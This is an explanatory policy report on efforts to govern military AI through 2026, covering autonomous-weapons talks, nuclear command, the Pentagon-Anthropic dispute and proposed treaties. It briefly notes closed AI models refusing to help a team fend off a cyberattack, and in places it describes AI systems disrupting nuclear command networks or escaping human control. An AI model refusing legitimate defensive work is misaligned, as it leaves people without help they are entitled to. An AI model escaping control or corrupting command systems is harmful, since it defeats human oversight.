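The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and biotechnology were making biology's destructive power more accessible. He noted that the convention has no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 review conference could take up the report (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*).

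Agreement in Geneva would produce recommendations, which the review conference would also have to approve by consensus. The new group on verification could start work only after that, and it might take years to get as far as negotiators had by 2001. In the meantime, a government that suspects another of using AI to build a biological weapon can ask for an explanation, complain to the Security Council or rely on its own intelligence services.

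## What limits have states accepted on AI that operates weapons?

No treaty requires a human to approve an attack. The United States and China have said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and 128 states have agreed on how to describe a lethal autonomous weapon, but neither is legally binding. Armies must still obey the ordinary law of war whatever software they use, and much of the diplomatic debate is about whether that law is enough.

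### The decision to launch a nuclear weapon

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they set up no way to check compliance. The agreement probably required little change from either government, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine make that decision.

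The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which a human must make. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had combined the sensor data and presented an attack as almost certain, a human could still have made the final decision, but would have been less likely to notice the mistake. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that many experts worry about this and warn that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch.

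An AI system could also start a crisis without anyone ordering it to. In September 2026, American and Chinese specialists warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

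The UN General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command, control and communications in 2025. On 6 November its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a non-binding resolution on the subject by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution encouraged states to study the dangers together and called on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to keep humans in ultimate control.

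When the American delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, it said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare considers the vote on nuclear command consistent with this outlook. The objection is to who makes the rules, so a government can hold it and still agree that humans should decide on nuclear war. A nuclear power might also fear that a debate among more than 190 governments would raise questions about how its secret command systems work.

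### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements and said that US-Chinese competition over AI would not affect it.

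Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement. China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Without a text, nobody can tell how far the promise goes. Bessent first spoke of "any" military decision and then of "major" actions. A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck without human approval would break the first version but probably not the second. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who switches on a weapon in the morning is involved in everything it attacks that afternoon, even without seeing the targets.

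The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional weapons. But the Lima statement is firmer, since both governments published it and it refers to one identifiable decision. A president who wanted to abandon the Shenzhen understanding could say that Bessent had described it loosely.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

Formal talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 they adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before armies had put them into wide use. They adopted their latest protocol, on unexploded munitions left after a war, in 2003.

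A Group of Governmental Experts held 30 days of formal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems between 2024 and 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, described such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This description covers a drone that searches an area, chooses a vehicle and strikes it, but apparently not a missile that steers itself to a target an operator has chosen.

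The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a preparatory meeting a few days later, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Besides the description, the states agreed that the law of war applies to these weapons and that using them lawfully requires human judgement and control. They also agreed that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects, and listed measures on risk reduction and accountability.

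In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. The states agreed on these points "without prejudging" whether they would ever become law.

### Is the existing law enough?

Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a road for three hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, requires the commander to attack only military targets and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. When the drone takes off, the commander does not know which vehicle it will find or who will be nearby.

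Governments that oppose new rules can answer that the commander must limit the area, the time and the type of target until the attack is lawful, and that if this is impossible, the attack is already illegal. Governments that want a treaty reply that the law does not specify how wide an area or how long a patrol is acceptable, so each army will decide for itself. If the drone hits an ambulance, it may also be hard to convict anyone of a war crime, because nobody intended to attack it.

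At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions or bans. Its delegate accepted that human control matters but said each state should choose how to exercise it. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm in war. It called the CCW the best place to discuss them and said moving the discussion to another forum would be counterproductive.

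The United States prefers open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States has argued for years that more precise weapons can spare civilians. Whether they do depends on the weapon and the battlefield. A drone may identify a tank in a desert more reliably than a frightened soldier does, but do badly in a crowded town.

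China told the September meeting that it supports "continuous development of rules" within the convention and wanted a mandate that every party could accept. It has long sounded more open to a ban than the other two powers, but it defines unacceptable weapons narrowly. In a 2018 paper it described them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch and that expand their own abilities by learning. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on these terms would leave China free to build most of the autonomous weapons that other states worry about.

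Seven countries led the push for a binding treaty: three from Latin America (Brazil, Mexico and Panama), three from Europe (Ireland, Austria and Belgium), and New Zealand. Austria told the September meeting that humans must always remain in control and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. It wanted a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, also wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

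Russia and Austria both endorsed human control in these statements, but they disagree about who decides what "human control" means. The September report passed by consensus partly because it left that question open.

### How consensus weakened the Geneva mandate

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted in the First Committee for a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

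That vote overstates support for a treaty, because "an instrument" could be voluntary. Jurist reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding text or were open to it. That is still a majority of the world's governments, but the CCW, like the working group on biological weapons, decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on the subject, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. The group of seven wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed in closed meetings. Løvold works for Lex International, a funding group that favours a treaty, but the direction of the changes is clear from the successive wordings.

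| Time | Wording under discussion | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Talks on a treaty, with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the talks and the treaty in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | A treaty, with new rules only "where appropriate" |
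| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No promise of a treaty |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force undecided, but bans still on the agenda |
| About 3:30 | "Elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions | Neither negotiations nor bans guaranteed |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. The United States had also worked to soften the text during the week. According to The Science Diplomat, it had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

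The conference ended on 21 November. Under the final mandate, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The parties will decide, and any of them will be able to object at that stage too.

The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that the process should work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows subject to regulation, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). That would be useful even without a treaty, because armies would find it harder to claim that they did not know which weapons others considered forbidden. A Guardian report more bluntly described the talks as a collapse, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks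 Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

The majority accepted so little because rejecting the last text would have left it with no mandate. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that negotiators insisted the compromise was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. The consensus rule has a purpose, because the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons belong to the states that object, and a treaty they refused to join would not bind them. But the rule also lets a state take part in the talks for years, weaken each draft and then reject the result.

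Campaigners want to move negotiations out of the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) says that supporters "must take the issue elsewhere". Governments have done this before, negotiating the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the CCW after talks inside it had disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban.

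### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

In the 2017 short film "Slaughterbots", which the Future of Life Institute helped produce, swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill people. Some specialists think such swarms would belong in the same category as nuclear and chemical weapons. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst, argued this about armed drones that work together without human direction in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020).

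The argument for counting autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction is that one person could use them to kill thousands. Killing that many people with rifles takes many soldiers, because someone has to aim each rifle. If drones find and attack their own targets, one person can launch 10,000 of them as easily as ten. Drones that cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians would also kill indiscriminately, much as nerve gas does. The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction could cover such drones because it includes future weapons of comparable effect.

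Sceptics answer that "comparable" is a high standard. If each of 10,000 drones had an even chance of killing one person, the swarm would kill about 5,000. That would be an atrocity, but the Hiroshima bomb killed many times more. Jamming, nets, gunfire and bad weather can also stop some of the drones, and an army can use a swarm against tanks in open country without harming civilians. Governments do not class incendiary bombs as weapons of mass destruction, even though American firebombs killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945.

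Those who call drone swarms weapons of mass destruction can point out that chemical weapons count as such even when they kill few people, as in the Tokyo sarin attack. The category therefore depends on what a type of weapon could do. But the term "drone swarm" covers everything from a dozen reconnaissance aircraft to a swarm designed for mass killing. The strongest case is for applying the label only to the largest, fully autonomous anti-personnel swarms.

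Even then, the label "weapon of mass destruction" would change little in law. No treaty bans such weapons as a class. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans placing them in orbit, which has little bearing on drones, and Security Council Resolution 1540 covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American criminal law already defines the term broadly enough to include an ordinary bomb, so a terrorist with a single explosive drone could be charged under it.

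Requiring human approval for each attack would deal with the danger more directly. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each target, one operator would take about 83 hours to approve 10,000 attacks, and even 100 operators would need 50 minutes. A large army could find the operators, but it could no longer kill thousands of people with a single command, and a small group would lose most of the advantage of having a swarm. Terrorists would ignore such a rule, so stopping them depends on controlling who can buy the drones and the software.

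### Declarations without legal force

Governments that will not sign a treaty can still make non-binding commitments. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. The endorsing states promised, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, test systems thoroughly, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

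The first version, from February 2023, also said that states should keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The version that states endorsed that November left this out. Biden and Xi accepted the principle a year later.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has lost support from the largest powers. The United States and China backed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, the United States supported the final document but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither signed. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

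The A Coruña declaration had 20 points and was not legally binding. It called for human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed the poor result on a "prisoner's dilemma". In such a dilemma, each side gains by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead, even though both would be better off if both held back.

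That explains why states hesitate to give up faster or more independent weapons. It explains less well why they would hesitate to commit to testing and training, which an army needs anyway because an unreliable weapon may hit its own soldiers. Officials also told reporters that uncertainty about future relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to commit. Ukraine's signature suggests that a state at war can still accept some limits, although signing a voluntary text is easier than following it in combat.

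The UN held its first consultation on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure. Participants broadly agreed to keep talking but reached no other consensus.

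The consultation did cover systems that recommend targets for humans to approve, which the CCW talks largely leave out. American forces used one such system, Maven, to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Maven does not fit the description of an autonomous weapon because humans approve its recommendations. Many participants warned that such systems speed up decisions so much that people have less time to think. An officer who approves hundreds of suggested targets a day without time to examine them may add very little judgement, even though this satisfies a rule that a human must be involved.

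### The Pentagon and Anthropic

States have not agreed on limits, so an AI company might try to write its own into its contracts. Anthropic's attempt is the main test so far. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the appeals court's account of the events. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but would not drop its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

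On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Governments usually use the term for the risk that a hostile state will tamper with equipment, but the department applied it to an American company that had openly said which uses it would not allow.

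The courts could reach different results because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. The California judge who ruled against the Pentagon in August found that it had punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI. The September appeals ruling concerned the other power, a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). An army has reason to worry about this, because commanders who plan an operation around a tool need to know that its maker will not change it halfway through.

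Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon may keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law.

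### Can a contract restrain an army?

A contract has some advantages over a treaty. Two parties can agree on it in weeks and make its terms as specific as they like. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can also see some of what the customer does and refuse to continue. Suppliers also know their products' weaknesses, and Amodei's statement that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons was a technical warning as well as a moral position.

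The main weakness of relying on companies to refuse is that the army can buy from another supplier. Suppose five companies can supply a suitable model, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing to allow autonomous attacks. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so at least one agrees about two-thirds of the time. Real companies' decisions are not independent, because each can see a rival lose a contract for refusing. The government can also train its own model or download one with open weights.

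The Pentagon's response to Anthropic makes future refusals more expensive. A company that the government labels a risk loses income from its own contract and also from work with other defence contractors, which are barred from using its products on Pentagon projects. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

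The appeals court's reasoning also creates a difficulty for any supplier that wants its limits to work. An army can ignore a purely written limit on a classified network, where the company can't see how its model is used. The company can prevent the forbidden use by building the limit into the model, but the department can then cite that ability as a security risk, which strengthens the case for excluding the supplier.

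Contract terms also do not bind adversaries. Anthropic's refusal did nothing to restrain Russia or China, whose armed forces rely on their own suppliers. This is the main reason to doubt that companies can substitute for governments, even if every American developer kept its restrictions. A company can also relax its terms as easily as it adopted them when business is bad.

Contracts can still give lawmakers time to act. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to replace Claude, and the dispute alerted the public and Congress to a question that officials might otherwise have settled in private. After that, the limits depend on the law, because a clause that permits "any lawful use" permits autonomous attack for as long as the law does. If Congress prohibited attacks without human approval, or the United States joined a treaty that did, the same clause would no longer permit such attacks with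 any supplier's AI.

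## What new agreements have been proposed, and would the major powers accept them?

The proposals range from a short promise not to use AI for biological weapons to a worldwide halt in training more powerful models. The United States, China and Russia have accepted none of them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for incidents, but within days President Trump said he did not want to work with President Xi on governing the technology. A ban limited to using AI for biological weapons has the best chance of being accepted, because all three countries have already renounced those weapons. It would be much harder to agree on what governments must require of AI companies.

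### Six proposals

According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system.

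The United States and China could make the first promise by themselves, in a joint statement of a few sentences like their Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They could build on unofficial contacts. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, discusses shared concerns about AI-enabled biological risks. A joint statement would be quick to negotiate, but it would not cover private developers unless the two governments also promised to control them.

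More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and on ways to enforce those limits. The organisers' examples include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, controlling nuclear weapons and carrying out mass surveillance. The call is an appeal rather than a draft treaty, so it does not specify how much help with a weapon would be prohibited.

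Jackson and colleagues trace red lines in AI policy to a 2024 summit in Seoul, where 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement and 16 developers signed safety commitments. China did not sign the statement, but Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, signed the developers' commitments.

A third idea is an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed one in May 2023. It would inspect the most capable AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy those systems. Countries accept the nuclear agency's inspections in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agency would need to offer something comparable, such as access to computing power.

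*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments could therefore appoint AI inspectors before agreeing on what to ban. Until they agreed, the inspectors could report what a model can do but could not call it a violation.

The most drastic plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and require approval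 for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence, and would police the limits mainly by tracking AI chips.

Under these limits, nobody could train another DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, open-weight models from 2025 whose training took roughly four and five times the permitted number of operations. People could keep using existing models, so the agreement would stop AI from giving much more help with weapons than it does now, but would not reduce the help it already gives. Misuse is a secondary concern for Scher and colleagues, whose main aim is to keep AI from escaping human control. They concede that their plan would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

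UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a less drastic proposal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He said they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

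The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) adds that he wanted to hold AI companies to account as governments do the makers of aircraft and medicines. He asked for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons but used the looser word "framework" for his other proposals. A year is very short by UN standards, since the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years to reach a mandate to draft rules.

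Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

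| Proposal | What it would forbid or require | Whom it would bind | Who would oversee it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China understanding | No use of AI to make biological weapons | Two governments at first | Nobody at first | Other weapons, and private developers unless the text covers them |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | A list of unacceptable uses and behaviours | All states | Undecided | The exact limits |
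| Inspection agency | Inspections and audits of the most capable systems | Member states and their developers | The agency | The limits that inspectors would apply |
| MIRI draft | No training above 10^24 operations, and no research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | A council led by the two countries | Models that already exist |
| Guterres's framework | Common baselines, tests and safeguards | UN members | An independent body, not yet designed | Specific prohibitions |
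| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts | Nobody, since it is voluntary | The signatories | Deadlines and common limits on risk |

### A treaty in five articles

None of these proposals is a finished treaty on weapons of mass destruction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, a companion to the MIRI plan, has detailed articles, but they concern superintelligence. A treaty limited to weapons could be much shorter and borrow most of its language from existing agreements. Its minimum articles might read roughly as follows:

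1. **Definition.** A covered system is an AI system that substantially increases people's ability to make a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon, compared with sources that do not use AI.
2. **Prohibition.** No party may use AI to make a weapon that it has promised not to make, or use AI to help anyone else make one unlawfully.
3. **Control of companies.** Each party must outlaw the same conduct by companies and individuals, and must make developers test and safeguard covered systems.
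4. **Exceptions.** Work for medical, protective and other peaceful purposes remains lawful.
5. **Reporting.** Each party must tell the others when it learns of a covered system or of a serious attempt to misuse one.

The word "substantially" in the first article would need a measurable definition, as "significantly" does in Anthropic's policy. Negotiators would have to specify a test, a pass mark and who runs the test. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* avoids a similar problem by treating any unauthorised training above its limits as aimed at superintelligence. A weapons treaty could likewise cover every model above a compute threshold until tests showed that it should be exempt. This rule would be simple to apply, but it would miss small biological design tools that fall below the threshold.

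Each government would also prefer a definition that covered mainly its rival's systems. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that in talks on conventional arms China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A high compute threshold could similarly cover American models but not Chinese ones if Chinese developers matched American models using less computing power for training. A test of how often models refuse dangerous questions would favour the United States, since the American government's testers found that leading Chinese models refuse less often.

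For governments, the prohibition in the second article mostly repeats existing law. Its wording is awkward because of nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers may lawfully keep these weapons, and they use powerful computers to simulate warheads that they no longer test. They would not agree to stop using AI for this work. But if the treaty exempts them, other countries will object that it repeats the inequality of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would have promised almost nothing. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by leaving nuclear weapons out. This would reduce safety little, because a would-be bomb maker's main obstacle is getting fissile material, not knowledge.

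The third article would add the most to existing law, especially in biology, where the convention does not expressly require governments to outlaw private assistance. It would also cause the fiercest dispute, which would be over open weights, because no government can promise that safeguards on them will last. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, and Pakistan told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. Clement Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the same meeting that closed American models had refused to help his team fight off a cyberattack, so the team used an open Chinese one.

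American companies disagree too. Roytburg observes that OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and favour the kind of testing rules that a few rich companies can most easily meet. A compromise might require tests before the release of any covered system and set a stricter pass mark for models with open weights. China would probably resist even this if its companies had more to lose from the stricter mark.

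Negotiators could copy the fourth article from the Biological Weapons Convention, which permits work according to its purpose. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would instead let a 15-member council approve exceptions, including for medical technology, by a two-thirds vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on this council but have no veto, so even if they all supported an exception, they would need five more votes. The United States and China are unlikely to let other governments decide which medical research they may do.

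A test of purpose avoids the vote, but a weapons laboratory can claim to be preparing a defence, and outsiders can suspect an innocent site. Lewis gives the example of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. He says the United States suspected biological weapons, though American officials at the time alleged that the factory was making an ingredient for nerve agent.

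The fifth article raises the question of how much countries should reveal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would require a country to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before it began and to hand over the training code. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead. A weapons treaty could require much less, such as a summary of test results and incidents, but a hostile government could learn even from a summary which company's model is worth stealing. Incident reports would also be sensitive. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries in its five cases of worrying biological research, but under this article the American government would have to decide whether to share its suspicions with the country concerned.

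### Does agreement need another missile crisis?

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, considers calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality. He sets out three conditions for success and thinks the world does not meet them.

The parties must first see the danger in the same way. Lewis attributes the arms control agreements of the Cold War to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and to leaders who remembered the Second World War and feared nuclear war. AI has produced no comparable shock. The parties must also agree that the danger requires action. Lewis finds China and Russia unwilling to discuss it seriously with the United States. He thinks China worries about AI's use as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without pausing development.

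His third condition is to limit the number of participants, because each new one makes agreement harder. He therefore rules out the United Nations as a starting point. Talks between the United States and China alone would be simpler, but Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to join. He also opposes letting company leaders take part as equals with states, since this could turn negotiations into seminars. The Paris Call, which more companies than countries signed, is a poor model by that standard.

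Lewis doubts that a new agreement is needed or likely to be reached. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. AI can help design more sophisticated weapons but does not solve these problems. He would begin by asking what existing agreements, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, still lack.

This part of Lewis's case is weaker than his three conditions. He counts only two uses of biological weapons, in a salad bar and a subway car, leaving out the anthrax letters of 2001 and the Japanese army's use of plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. Aum Shinrikyo's failures also suggest that making an effective biological weapon is difficult. If the difficulty of production has held attackers back, AI that helps with production matters more than he allows. His point about unpredictability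 applies mainly to governments, which want to control the effects of their weapons, and less to a terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible.

The military drawbacks of biological weapons can make an agreement easier to reach. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The United States and the Soviet Union then submitted identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention in August 1971, although they were bitter rivals and no biological disaster had forced them to act. This precedent supports Lewis's preference for starting with few participants, but it counts against the idea that agreement must wait for a crisis. It also shows that a promise that is easy to make may not be kept, because the Soviet Union began to expand its secret programme soon after signing.

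Talks can be worth holding even if they produce no treaty. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued in July 2026, before Lewis wrote, that discussions on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China would learn about American weaknesses in the same way, which Lewis might consider a drawback. He suspects that Beijing may enter negotiations to slow American progress.

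Scher and colleagues accept much of his political diagnosis but draw a different conclusion. They want a text ready for when leaders become alarmed, because negotiators who start from nothing could lose years. They also fear that delay will make limits harder to monitor as AI chips spread and algorithms improve. Their plan has to satisfy his third condition at first and abandon it later, because an agreement small enough to negotiate may not work for long. They estimate that an American pause would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else did.

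### How a race for superiority could look from Beijing

An agreement may also depend on what each government believes the other is planning. Nathan Paxton, who directs biological policy work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues in the organisation's *Trump-Xi Summit* that the contest over AI could itself make a country fear that its rival wants biological weapons.

In September 2026 Anthropic published its five cases, and Google reported a user who had tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. Paxton starts from the difficulty of reading a rival's intentions. Because biological tools are dual-use, governments have to judge those intentions from the rival's wider strategy. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders generally assume the worst about one another and that suspicion in one area spreads to others.

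He then considers how American debates about AI might sound in China. Politicians and company leaders, including Senator Ted Cruz and Amodei, have called for the United States to keep its lead and prevent China from sharing in the gains. Prominent figures say the technology has a 10 to 25 per cent chance of ending humanity. Chinese leaders may conclude that a country seeking sole control of something so dangerous intends to use it against them. They might then take American biodefence research for a weapons programme and expand their own work, which would alarm Washington in turn. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, because each side feels less safe when the other tries to protect itself.

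Paxton presents this as a possibility and offers no evidence that China has changed its view of American biological research. It is plausible, though, because something similar happened in the Cold War. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991. Chinese officials have also demanded answers for years about the US Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, so AI would add to a suspicion they already voice in public.

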